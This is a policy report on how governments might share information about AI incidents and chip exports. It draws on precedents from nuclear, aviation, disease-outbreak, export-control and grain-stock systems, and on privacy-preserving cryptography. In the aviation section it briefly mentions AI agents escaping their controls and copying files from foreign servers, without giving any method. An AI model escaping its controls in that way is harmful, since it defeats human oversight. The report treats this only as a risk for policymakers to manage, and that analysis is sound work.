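The enforcer should therefore publish unless the violator won't give in and the neighbour would copy it. Hiding a violation works only if the neighbour trusts the violator enough to obey when it hears nothing. If the neighbour knows that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, silence reassures it less.

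To see whether American officials reasoned this way, Carnegie and Carson used declassified documents on states that had secretly sought nuclear weapons since the late 1960s. They recorded whether officials thought a programme could be reversed, and how many other countries they expected to respond with weapons of their own. The United States hid programmes that it thought were irreversible and likely to be copied, and otherwise shared what it knew. Israel's is the classic example of a hidden programme, according to Carson's interview. American leaders have long feared that exposing it would make other governments expect more violations and lead some to seek weapons themselves.

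The documents give direct evidence of motive, which statistics on disclosures can't. But Carnegie and Carson had to leave out Yugoslavia because key American documents are still classified, and they left out Iran because the case was still open. Researchers may not yet be able to study the most sensitive cases.

A more secure IAEA wouldn't persuade an enforcer to share in such a case, because the enforcer wants nobody to act on the information, and the IAEA would use it to reach a conclusion and circulate that conclusion. If states agreed to limit AI, a member that caught another cheating might face the same choice. It would have more reason to keep quiet if it couldn't stop the cheating and expected a third member to start cheating as well. Ordinary incident reports carry less of this risk, because an accident at one company gives other countries no military reason to cheat.

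### Outbreaks and the punishment of those who report them

A country that reports a disease outbreak may receive medical help, but its trading partners may close their borders. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) note that the risk of closures discourages governments from looking for outbreaks as well as reporting them. Governments have tried to manage this problem since 1851, when they held the first international sanitary conference, on cholera. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (2026) describes the bargain that followed, in which states would report disease and limit health measures that harmed trade.

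The World Health Organization (WHO) advised against trade and travel barriers during the 2009 influenza pandemic, but 47 states imposed them anyway. *Domestic politics and the WHO’s International Health Regulations* (Worsnop 2016) argues that governments used the barriers as political cover, to avoid losing support at home. About a quarter of states imposed barriers both then and during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop 2017) adds that states have a reason to hide outbreaks because others can't credibly promise not to overreact. Conditional disclosure would solve this problem if governments could bind themselves in advance.

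In November 2021, South Africa quickly told the world about a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron. Within days, Britain, the United States, the European Union and many others restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant had already spread elsewhere. The South African government complained that the country was suffering for being good at detecting variants. Other governments could see this, but one episode can't show whether any of them reported more slowly as a result.

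Data on the timing of outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014 suggest more broadly that delays occurred partly because governments were unwilling to report, not only because they were unable to. The best-known delay came just before the 2003 SARS epidemic, which reached 29 countries. China's health ministry reported 300 cases to the WHO on 11 February, and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November, almost three months earlier.

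*Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links wider internet access and a freer press to shorter delays in reporting outbreaks. One possible reason is that a government gains less by hiding an outbreak that people will hear about anyway. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found that the gap between informal reports and the WHO's was associated with civil liberties and human development. Neither finding shows that freedom itself speeds up reporting, since freer and richer countries may also have better laboratories and communications.

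Stronger evidence about incentives comes from Africa, where reporting meningitis first became riskier and later brought a reward. In 1987, an outbreak struck the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Saudi Arabia then required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries where meningitis was common. The vaccine was too expensive for many pilgrims, so a government that reported cases might cause trouble for its citizens. After another large outbreak in 1996, the WHO formed a group to supply subsidised vaccines to countries that could show their cases had passed an epidemic threshold.

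*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined whether 54 African countries reported any cases each year. Measles served as the comparison because neither policy affected it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the yearly change in the share of countries reporting differed from the trend before 1988.

| | Under the Saudi rules, 1989–1995 | With the vaccine scheme, 1997–2002 |
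|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Measles | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Meningitis compared with measles | −3.4 | +6.6 |

Among 54 countries, 5 or 6 percentage points is about three countries a year. The changes for measles could easily be due to chance. Compared with measles, the rise in meningitis reporting is statistically strong, but the earlier fall is only marginally significant.

Most of the countries that stopped reporting had few cases to begin with. In the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of epidemics, reporting fell much less. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that Saudi officials wouldn't have believed a country in the belt that claimed to have no cases, whereas other countries could stay silent without raising as much doubt. If the same is true of AI, a country with several leading AI companies would find it hard to claim it had no incidents, but a country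 with a small industry could hide an incident more easily.

The number of countries that report depends on how many have outbreaks as well as how many admit to them. If the Saudi rules had led to more vaccination, there might have been less meningitis to report, but reports from the belt should then have fallen too. More vaccination also would not explain the rise after 1996, since a scheme that supplied vaccines should, if anything, have reduced outbreaks.

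The timing of the policies is a bigger problem. Saudi Arabia introduced its rules after an exceptional year in which the number of countries reporting peaked, so some decline was likely anyway. The later rise is harder to explain this way, because reporting kept growing after the 1996 epidemic. But the WHO standardised meningitis reporting around the time the vaccine scheme began. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that better methods should have increased reporting most in the belt, whereas it grew more outside. They still caution that their data can't prove causation.

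Even so, the study gives some reason to think that a useful reward can persuade silent governments to report. Laxminarayan and colleagues note that Indonesia made access to vaccines a condition of sharing bird flu samples in 2008. For AI incidents, the closest equivalent might be early access to repairs, or experts who help contain the damage. The reward has to outweigh the punishment, though, and an international body can make the punishment worse. *Provoking Barriers* argues that when the WHO declares an international emergency, it may encourage the barriers it advises against, because states face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

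A government can also fail to report an outbreak because nobody has told it about one. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), field epidemiologists described political and economic obstacles to reporting below the national level, and shortages of staff and laboratory capacity. They thought a culture of reporting and support from officials would help. A reward that reaches only the national government may do little to encourage a local official who expects trouble for passing on bad news. The same would apply to an engineer at an AI company, whose report has to get past managers before any government can decide whether to share it.

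## Histories of four older information-sharing systems

Governments have for decades exchanged reports of what went wrong at nuclear plants and on aircraft, even though, as with AI, both they and the people involved have reasons to keep quiet. They also tell each other which buyers they have refused sensitive goods and how much grain they hold. These four systems are old enough to show who joined later, who withheld information and what happened when members fell out.

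### Nuclear accidents

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators noticed in time. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the operators there did not notice in time, and part of the reactor core melted. They had not been warned about the near miss at Davis-Besse even though both plants were in the same country, so warnings were even less likely to reach operators abroad.

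A committee of the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, started the Incident Reporting System as a trial in 1980, according to an OECD recommendation. The agency now runs the system jointly with the IAEA, and 37 countries took part in 2022, by the IAEA's count. Each country appoints authorised users, who submit its reports and share other countries' reports with people at home. These users also meet regularly to discuss the events, so those who submit nothing have to face the colleagues whose reports they read.

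Outsiders can read published digests of the lessons but don't take part in the exchange. Thurnherr suggested a similar arrangement for AI incident reports.

Members filed 246 reports in 2015–2017, according to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience*, and about 240 in the three years before, according to PreventionWeb's summary of the previous edition. The world had roughly 440 working reactors, so this is about one report per reactor every five years. The steady total suggests that members have kept reporting regularly, but it can't show whether they report everything useful.

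The reporting system is for learning lessons, and it didn't help much in an emergency. On 28 April 1986, alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive particles from Chernobyl, where a Soviet reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening. Within five months, IAEA members had adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), under which a state must warn others of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border.

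The treaty needed only three states to take effect, which it did on 27 October. In the models of coalitions, a threshold this low tends to leave members providing benefits to free riders. But a promise to give warning places almost no burden on a state until it has an accident, so early members had little reason to wait for others. More than 120 countries have since joined.

When the IAEA receives notice of a nuclear accident, it must immediately inform the parties to the treaty, all its own member states and any other state that the accident may physically affect. A country that stays out of the treaty therefore gets most of the benefit, so governments didn't join to receive warnings that outsiders miss. They may have joined because they wanted their neighbours to make the same promise, or because refusing just after Chernobyl would have looked terrible.

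The state where the accident happened must report what it knows about the time, place, facility involved, assumed or established cause, and likely development. It can therefore send a notice before it understands what went wrong. A similar rule for AI would remove one excuse for delay, since companies and governments may need weeks to establish what an AI agent did.

The treaty has no inspectors to look for accidents that a government hasn't reported, but radiation monitors in other countries can detect some of them. In autumn 2017, monitors across much of Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of an accident that could explain it, and none said it did. Measurements and wind patterns pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant processes used nuclear fuel, but Russia denied any accident there.

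The amounts that reached other countries were too small to be dangerous, so even a government that knew the source could argue that it did not have to notify anyone. A threshold based on harm abroad prevents a flood of trivial warnings, but it also gives a government that would rather stay silent a respectable reason to do so.

AI incidents will often be harder to detect than nuclear ones. An AI agent that copies files from a foreign server releases no radiation for a third country to measure, and even the victim may not notice, as in the Medicare breach. A treaty on AI warnings would therefore depend more on its members' honesty. The nuclear precedent still suggests keeping two channels, a fast one for sending a few facts to everyone at risk and a slower one for specialists to discuss near misses.

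### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency that grew out of a convention signed by 52 states in Chicago in 1944. It now has 193 members. Annex 13 to the convention sets out how member states investigate accidents and serious incidents.

Suppose an aircraft built in France, registered in Ireland and flown by a Turkish airline is badly damaged while landing in Kenya. Kenya appoints an investigator in charge and tells the other three states, each of which can send a representative. Under the timetable in *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), Kenya produces a preliminary report within 30 days, later sends a draft of the final report to the states involved for comment, and publishes the final version within 12 months. If the investigation takes longer, Kenya publishes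 a statement on each anniversary of the accident.

Anyone can read the final report, but ICAO members also get a role in the investigation when one of their airlines or manufacturers is involved. If Kenya investigates an accident involving a French aircraft, for example, France can learn of a fault before Kenya publishes its conclusions. States also join because their airlines need to fly abroad, which is difficult outside ICAO's common rules. The Soviet Union stayed out until 1970, two years after its national airline began flying to New York. States accepted the duty to report accidents as part of a package they wanted for other reasons.

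Investigators can check what a government tells them against wreckage, flight recorders and radar records. The other states' representatives also watch for bias. If Kenya were inclined to blame the aircraft rather than its own air traffic controllers, the French representative would probably object.

Within a country, prosecutors, journalists and employers may still use accident reports against the people who gave evidence. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* warns that using safety information for other purposes may make less of it available in future. ICAO first dealt with this problem through guidance. After its 2013 assembly called for stronger protection, experts worked on new rules, according to an ICAO manual. ICAO workshop slides state that cockpit recordings are now protected from the moment of an accident and remain protected after the final report is published.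 A national authority can still release a protected record after weighing the needs of justice against the effect on future investigations.

Many states have not put this protection into their laws. ICAO's auditors check whether a country's main aviation law keeps cockpit recordings from the public and from uses other than investigation. The worldwide compliance score was 48.91% in October 2020, according to slides on SKYbrary (2020), an aviation safety site. The international system works anyway, so it evidently doesn't need good legal protection everywhere. But pilots in countries without such laws may say less to investigators, which the score doesn't measure.

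#### Why pilots report near misses

An aircraft's near miss leaves no wreckage, so sometimes only the crew knows about it. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots but not its competitors'.

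The United States then set up a confidential reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976 and removes names before sharing reports, so the regulator that can punish pilots never learns who wrote them. Even if the regulator learns of an unintentional violation some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

In a hypothetical example, a pilot who strayed from the assigned altitude faces a $1,000 fine and thinks there is a 10% chance of getting caught. Staying silent costs the pilot $100 on average, while reporting without protection costs $1,000. If reporting protects the pilot from the fine, it takes half an hour of paperwork and removes the $100 risk, so the pilot has a selfish reason to report. The protection excludes crimes and accidents so that people can't use it to escape responsibility for serious harm.

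A government could offer a similar deal to engineers at AI companies, but no higher authority can offer one to governments. A state that reports a near miss can't get immunity from its own voters, or from neighbours who decide to restrict its products. Confidential reporting can more easily explain how bad news gets from pilots to a national office than why that office would send it abroad.

#### How well the analogy fits AI

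Political leaders now cite aviation as an example to follow in sharing reports of AI incidents. The comparison works best for widely used commercial AI models. Airlines in a hundred countries may fly the same type of aircraft, so they all benefit from learning about its faults. Governments whose hospitals or banks run the same AI model would benefit in a similar way. The company that built the model, like an aircraft manufacturer, would also benefit from taking part in the investigation.

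The Chicago Convention's reporting system works much less well for military technology. The convention covers only civil aircraft, so its members never agreed to report on military aircraft, which they most wanted to hide. When a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Soviet crews secretly recovered the flight recorders, and their government kept them from investigators. Russia handed over the tapes only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Many AI models have both civil and military uses, so governments would find it harder to separate what they must report from what they may keep secret.

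Aviation reports are also usually safe to publish. A description of a faulty sensor rarely helps anyone crash an aircraft on purpose, but an account of how an AI agent escaped its controls might show someone how to repeat the escape. Aircraft stay in service for decades, so a final report is still useful after a year, but a company may have replaced an AI model several times by then. An information-sharing system for AI would need something closer to aviation's 30-day preliminary report, with the technical details held back until developers had fixed the weakness.

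### Refused export licences

During the Cold War, Western countries and their allies coordinated their exports through a committee called COCOM to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Its 17 members ended it in March 1994 and began planning a successor that would include some of the countries it had targeted. Russia joined the talks in 1995, and 33 states founded the successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in 1996, according to the Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015). It covers conventional weapons and *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

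The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest precedent for exchanging sensitive data on the chip trade. When a member refuses a licence for goods on the two most sensitive dual-use lists, it notifies the other members, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. The notice gives the item, the quantity, the buyer, any agents, the final user and the reason for the refusal. For less sensitive goods, members report only total refusals, twice a year. These totals may show that a country is trying to buy a lot of something, but they don't help officials recognise a particular buyer.

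A refusal notice can be misused, since exporters' governments also learn from it that a customer is looking for a new supplier. Therefore, if a member approves a sale of an item on the sensitive lists that another member refused within the last three years, it has to inform all members within the same 30 to 60 days. It doesn't have to turn down the sale. Wassenaar members lack the power COCOM members had to veto each other's exports, according to the Arms Control Association. European Union countries have a stricter rule among themselves and must consult the government that refused a sale before they approve an essentially identical one.

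Sixty days is a long time to wait for a refusal notice in the chip trade. If one country refuses a smuggler's application on 1 March, the next country the smuggler tries may not receive the notice until the end of April. By then the chips could already be running in a data centre.

Wassenaar members treat the notices as confidential diplomatic messages, which makes them a club good. The lists of controlled goods are open to everyone, so a state that only wants a good list to copy has no need to join. Molnár, who heads the secretariat, calls the lists a "public good" in *General Debate Statement* (2026) and says that Wassenaar regularly discusses its work with 45 countries outside it.

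Nine more states have joined anyway, bringing the total to 42. Six are now in the European Union, and the others are South Africa, Mexico and India. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) writes that India and Mexico were at first sceptical of export control groups because they saw them as a barrier to advanced technology. They may have decided that membership would make such technology easier to buy.

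China applied in the 2000s, but its application stalled because members worried about its record on spreading weapons technology, and China lost interest. SIPRI suggests that members might reconsider the application. But because members send notices only about sales to non-members, admitting China would end the notices they receive about Chinese buyers, while China would start to receive everyone's notices about buyers elsewhere.

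#### Late notices

Nobody inspects licensing offices to check that they have sent all their notices. *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that about half of Wassenaar's members had filed refusals late. It also found that between 1996 and 2001 the United States had not told the Australia Group, a similar body for chemical and biological goods, about any of 27 refusals.

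The United States was pressing other countries to control exports more strictly, so it had little reason to hide these refusals. Neglect seems a more likely explanation than strategy. If so, an official responsible for sending notices on time would have helped more than a stronger promise or a more secure channel. The State Department replied that GAO's auditors had found no shortcomings that mattered for the spread of weapons. GAO disagreed and complained that the groups couldn't enforce their rules even when a member openly broke one.

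#### Russia's veto

Wassenaar's members take all decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, another member, put Russia at odds with most of the others. Brockmann and Héau write in *The multilateral export control regimes* that Russia reportedly blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies, and that a Dutch minister expected it to do the same for chip-making equipment. They add that Russia seemed willing to accept very few countries as chairs of the groups it belonged to. Russia has also prevented Montenegro from joining Wassenaar, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

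Routine work has continued. In December 2025 members agreed to change the controls on lasers, cameras and other goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reported that they were still exchanging information on transfers. Because the notices are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they have become fewer or less detailed.

There are good reasons to suspect that they have. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, writes that Russia has tended to treat the exchange as a chance to gather intelligence. Suppose the Dutch licensing office refuses to let a trading company in a non-member country buy chip-making equipment because it suspects the equipment will end up in Russia. Under the rules, the Netherlands should send every member, including Russia, the names of the company and its agents and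 the reason for refusing. Russian buyers would then know which intermediary to stop using.

Russia is a member of Wassenaar, and notices don't cover sales to members, so Wassenaar also gives the other members no routine way to tell each other about sales to Russia they have refused. They have cooperated outside Wassenaar. In *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the United Kingdom Parliament Committees*, the former American export control official describes how allied countries agreed on a common policy of refusing licences for controlled exports to Russia. They also adopted controls on goods that were on none of the international lists.

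The European Union has found a way around the veto for goods as well. In May 2025 its member states promised each other to control items that Wassenaar members could not agree on, and the Union then added quantum computers and very powerful chips to its own list. In November 2026 it extended these controls to less powerful chips designed for data centres and to more chip-making equipment, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of countries have adopted controls that Wassenaar members proposed and discussed but Russia vetoed.

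Wassenaar has thus remained useful as a place for experts to work out what a control should cover, even when they can't adopt it there. This does less for information sharing, because members have to report export refusals only for goods on Wassenaar's own lists. If an item appears only on the extra lists, other members may never hear that a country has refused to export it.

The United States, as well as Russia, has contributed to the decline. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings, and SIPRI notes that the United States has also used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. Officials will find it harder to treat an export refusal as a warning about a dangerous buyer if it may only be a trade tactic.

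Former American officials and researchers have proposed new groups without Russia, but none has attracted enough support to replace Wassenaar. SIPRI takes this as a sign that Wassenaar still plays a unique role. It may also survive because it costs little to maintain, and because a veto blocks new decisions but leaves the existing lists and reporting duties in place.

### Food stocks

Governments that fear a grain shortage may ban exports or buy in a hurry, which raises prices and frightens other governments into doing the same. Food prices jumped in 2007–2008 and again in 2010. According to an FAO paper from that period, the G20 group of large economies responded by launching the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) in September 2011. It covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans.

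The Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) began with the G20, Spain and seven other large exporters or importers, such as Egypt, Ukraine and Vietnam. It has since gained one more member, according to FAO's *Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS)*. Experts from these countries compile figures on harvests, trade, consumption, stocks and prices, which AMIS publishes for everyone. The OECD explains that AMIS is also meant to help governments coordinate their policies. Members therefore gain a place in the discussions and a chance to reassure another government before it bans exports, but they see few figures that aren't public.

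Stocks are the figures that members most often withhold or leave vague. An importer that admits to low stocks may have to pay more for its next shipment, and a government that admits to them may worry its own citizens. Some governments also don't know how much their countries hold. In June 2011, just before the new system's launch, eFeedLink (2011) quoted Amy Reynolds of the International Grains Council, whose estimates grain traders rely on. Reynolds called analysts' assumed figures for Chinese stocks "very notional" and doubted that China itself could measure its stocks with the accuracy wanted for the new system.

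Analysts fill such gaps with arithmetic:

$$\text{closing stocks} = \text{opening stocks} + \text{harvest} + \text{imports} - \text{consumption} - \text{exports}.$$

Analysts need a starting figure to estimate a country's crop stocks. The Food Security Portal's *Agricultural Market Information System* (2020) describes how they pick a year of low consumption and assume that stocks had fallen to a minimum by the end of that season. They then work forward from that year and adjust their estimates when the local press reports on stocks. If a country doesn't publish its trade figures, they can often trace its trade through its partners' records.

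This method catches implausible claims, but its errors build up. Suppose a country starts with 30 million tonnes in stock and consumes 100 million tonnes a year, and analysts overestimate consumption by just 1%. After ten years, their estimate of its stocks is 10 million tonnes too low. Something similar happened on a much larger scale with Chinese maize. In 2018 China revised its past harvests upward by about 266 million tonnes over a decade, and the US Department of Agriculture nearly doubled its estimate of the world's maize stocks.

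AMIS handles such doubts by publishing several estimates. Its monthly *Market Monitor* prints figures from the FAO, the US Department of Agriculture and the International Grains Council side by side, along with a second set of world totals that excludes China. Readers can see where the experts disagree and how much the totals depend on China's uncertain figures. This puts only mild pressure on a government that withholds data, since it can still read everyone else's. But the other governments lose little by tolerating it, because they still benefit from the rest of the data.

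Better information has not stopped AMIS members from restricting trade. India, a member from the start, banned most wheat exports in May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up prices and a heatwave had damaged India's own crop. AMIS may have prevented some other bans, but nobody can observe the bans that governments decided against.

Analysts could estimate a country's stock of AI chips with the same equation, using manufacturers' sales in place of harvests and worn-out chips in place of consumption. The errors would grow in the same way, and smuggled chips would not appear in the customs records of the country that received them. Such an estimate could still show that a government's own figure was far too low.

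### What the lasting systems have in common

The table compares whether members of each system can exclude outsiders and whether anyone can detect a missing report. Both points matter in the models.

| System | What outsiders miss | What can reveal a missing report |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear incident reports | The full reports and the meetings | Very little |
| Early warning of nuclear accidents | Very little | Radiation monitors abroad |
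| Aviation accident reports | A role in investigations, and easier access to foreign routes | Wreckage, recorders and other states' investigators |
| Wassenaar refusal notices | The notices | Very little, unless the buyer is caught elsewhere |
| AMIS | A place in the discussions | Trading partners' records and crop estimates |

The early warning treaty and AMIS give outsiders almost everything, which in theory should lead to free riding. Both have lasted, probably because members give up so little. Most governments never have to report a nuclear accident, and many would publish their harvest figures anyway. Excluding outsiders should matter more when members give up a lot with each report, as they would with a detailed account of how an AI model got past its safeguards.

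These systems don't seem to need outside checks to survive either. Members of the nuclear reporting system have kept filing reports for over 40 years, although hardly anyone could catch them if they stopped. But they share an interest in avoiding accidents, because a disaster at one plant can turn the public against nuclear power everywhere. Wassenaar has equally weak checks, and some of its members now want the goods that others are trying to keep from them. Its rules have survived, but the most sensitive cooperation has moved to smaller groups.

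All four systems rely on specialists who follow a standing procedure. A licensing officer or accident investigator doesn't need a minister to approve each exchange, and can usually keep sharing when ministers have stopped talking to each other. The systems also require only limited information. A refusal notice gives the reason for a decision but doesn't have to reveal the intelligence behind it, and the early warning treaty doesn't require a government to disclose the reactor's design. An arrangement for AI incidents could copy both features without solving the harder problem of how to share information about what a model can do.

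Several of the systems began or grew after a shock, such as Chernobyl or the jump in food prices. Many other shocks have produced no lasting cooperation, but they don't appear in a list of successful systems. These histories are therefore at most weak evidence that governments should have a plan ready for the next serious AI incident.

The same problem affects every feature these systems share. Suppose that 80% of all information-sharing arrangements, including those that collapsed, hold regular meetings of specialists. Four arrangements picked at random would all have such meetings 41% of the time, even if meetings did not help an arrangement survive. The cause may also run the other way, since specialists are more likely to keep meeting if the exchange is already useful. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the survivors with similar systems that failed, but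 systems that failed early often left few records.

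## Trials of tools for confidential sharing and for checking reports

A customs agency may want to know whether its country's AI chips reached a partner country. Sending the partner its export records would reveal the exporters' customers, and the agency would still have to trust the partner's reply. Cryptography can let the two countries' agencies compare records without showing them to each other. To check whether the records are true, the agencies need outside evidence, such as other countries' records, signals from the chips and inspections.

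### Comparing lists without showing them

*Private set intersection* lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common. Suppose country A has recorded chip shipments to country B numbered 12, 18 and 25. B has recorded arrivals numbered 12, 25 and 40, the last of which came from somewhere else. A wants to know which of its shipments never arrived, but B doesn't want to reveal what it buys from others.

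Each agency picks a secret number, 3 for A and 7 for B. To lock an entry, an agency raises it to the power of its secret number, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. For example, A locks 12 by calculating $12^3$, which is 1,728 and leaves a remainder of 11. The agencies can lock an entry in either order and get the same result, because $(x^3)^7 = (x^7)^3$.

| Shipment | Locked by A | Locked by B | Locked by both |
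|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 38 | 29 |
| 18 | 75 | – | 98 |
| 25 | 71 | 78 | 54 |
| 40 | – | 83 | 26 |

A sends B its locked entries, 11, 75 and 71. B locks them again and returns 29, 98 and 54 in the same order. B also locks its own entries and sends them in random order, and A locks those again to get 26, 29 and 54. A now sees that 29 and 54 are on both lists but 98, its entry for shipment 18, is not, so B has no record of that shipment. The agencies can investigate it without discussing the others.

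A also learns that B has one more arrival, but sees it only as a locked number. B learns that A recorded three shipments, but not which ones. With numbers this small, either agency could work out the other's secret by trying every possibility, so real systems use far larger ones. A could still cheat by listing shipments that never existed. If it entered every number from 1 to 100, it would learn B's whole list. B can prevent this by limiting the length of A's list, or the two can use serial numbers that are too long to guess.

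Private set intersection is a form of *secure multi-party computation*, in which several parties compute something from their combined data and learn only the result. Suppose countries A, B and C have 30,000, 50,000 and 20,000 advanced chips and want to know the total. Each country splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the other two.

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
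|---|---|---|---|
| **A's 30** | 12 | 45 | −27 |
| **B's 50** | −8 | 21 | 37 |
| **C's 20** | 33 | −40 | 27 |
| **Sum** | 37 | 26 | 37 |

Each country announces the sum of the pieces it holds, and the three sums add up to 100. But if A and B share their own figures with each other, they can subtract them from the total and get C's 20. Better encryption wouldn't prevent this, because A and B need only the total and their own figures. A separate technique, *differential privacy*, reduces this risk by adding random noise to the total.

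### What statistical offices have tried

At a United Nations exhibition in January 2022, statistical offices showed how researchers could run calculations on other countries' trade data without seeing the data itself, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *UN Global Expo Highlights UN Privacy-Enhancing Technology Lab Participation* (2022). The trial came from the UN PET Lab, where statistical offices and software developers test *privacy-enhancing technologies* (PETs). Offices from the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and Italy took part, and a United Nations guide (2023) describes their work.

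US records of maize exports to Canada should match Canada's records of maize imports from the United States. De Fondeville, Jug and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling International Collaboration via UN PET Lab*, point out that such figures often disagree. Published statistics are too coarse to show why, so the UN PET Lab wanted statistical offices to be able to compare more detailed records.

In one version of the trial, each office set up a computer holding its own data. Together, the computers calculated the total value of goods traded across all the offices, without any office disclosing how much of a particular good its country had traded. In another version, the offices sent encrypted data to a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer that outsiders can't read. Each office first received proof of which program the enclave was running. The program combined the data, added noise and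 produced a report with a signature that let later readers confirm who had supplied the data and that nobody had altered the report.

The offices used trade figures that were already public, so a leak would have done no harm. The trial showed that the software worked, but couldn't show whether governments would trust it with secrets. The United Nations guide doesn't give the trial's cost or measure what an attacker could have learned.

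Other trials give some idea of how much these tools slow computation. The guide reports that secure multi-party computation can make ordinary database queries up to 10,000 times slower, so a one-second query could take nearly three hours, though simple sums are much faster. Statistics Canada tried a related method, which computes directly on encrypted data, to train a program that sorts products into categories. De Fondeville and colleagues report that training took 15 seconds without encryption and 47 hours with it, and accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. A different design took 7 hours and lost almost no accuracy. Such delays could be acceptable to customs agencies that compare lists once a month, but they would be too long for a government warning others about an AI agent loose in their networks.

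Negotiating the use of a confidential-sharing tool may take longer than running it. In Boston, employers used secure multi-party computation to measure the pay gap between men and women without revealing their payrolls. The employers, city officials and researchers talked for nearly two years before the first calculation, which took very little time in comparison. The organisers had first looked for someone whom every employer would trust with the data, but found no one. States that can't agree on a trusted international body might turn to cryptography for the same reason.

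A trial in Italy showed how answers to questions about pooled data can leak information. The national statistical institute and the central bank matched invented records of households and mortgages by tax code. They passed the encrypted matches to a third party, which answered their questions about totals and counts. But the third party didn't check the number or kind of questions each side asked, so it couldn't always protect privacy. If states pooled chip records this way, one of them could ask for the value of all shipments to Malaysia, then for the value of all except one firm's. If the answers were $940 million and $900 million, that state would know the firm had bought $40 million worth.

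Differential privacy adds noise to the totals, which makes this trick less reliable. But noise large enough to hide a $40 million purchase would also hide a missing shipment of the same value, so the method suits governments that want to know roughly how far their totals disagree. To find a particular shipment, they need something like private set intersection, with a limit on the questions.

Most of these tools were still experimental when the United Nations published its guide *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, whose 18 case studies included only three systems in regular use. One of the pilots, at the US Department of Education, matched real student loan records held by two of the department's offices and produced averages close to those from the ordinary method.

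Cross-border trials have since moved on to sensitive data. The Government Digital Service's *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025) describes how British and American cancer institutes studied very rare childhood tumours while the British health service kept control of its records. OpenMined, a nonprofit that supplied software for the trade trial, is working with several statistical offices on a system that trains a shared model on data held in different countries.

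The partners in these trials were friendly. The Italian trial assumed that each side would follow the procedure, even if it was curious about the other's data. Rivals would need methods that still work when one side doesn't follow the procedure, and those usually require more computing.

### False entries

The main objection to these tools is that they protect data but do not ensure that it is accurate. If a clerk in country B types 81 instead of 18, country A will see a missing shipment that in fact arrived. If a smuggler bribes the clerk to enter 18 for a crate that went elsewhere, A will see a match. The cryptography works as intended in both cases. It can even make mistakes harder to fix, because nobody can look through the combined data for odd entries. The Boston team found it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to correct errors after employers had submitted their figures.

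Digital signatures partly solve this problem. If B's agency signs its list and the missing chips later turn up in China, A can prove that B vouched for a false record. An official who signs a false entry therefore has something to lose, but only if somebody finds the chips.

False entries are also harder to keep up when they have to match records that other people hold. The simplest check is to compare one country's exports with another's imports, but this produces many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 shipments pass between two countries in a year, smugglers divert 50 of them, and clerical errors cause mismatches in 3% of the rest. The countries will find about 350 mismatches, and only one in seven will involve smuggling. Investigators can use the mismatches to decide where to look, but a mismatch alone is not enough to accuse anyone.

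A smuggler can also make the records match by landing the chips in the declared country and then sending them on. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Investigators may still find signs of smuggling in the paperwork. C4ADS, an American nonprofit, studied trade records of Nvidia chips that passed through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia. Some valuable shipments had suspiciously round prices and no recorded weight or freight cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

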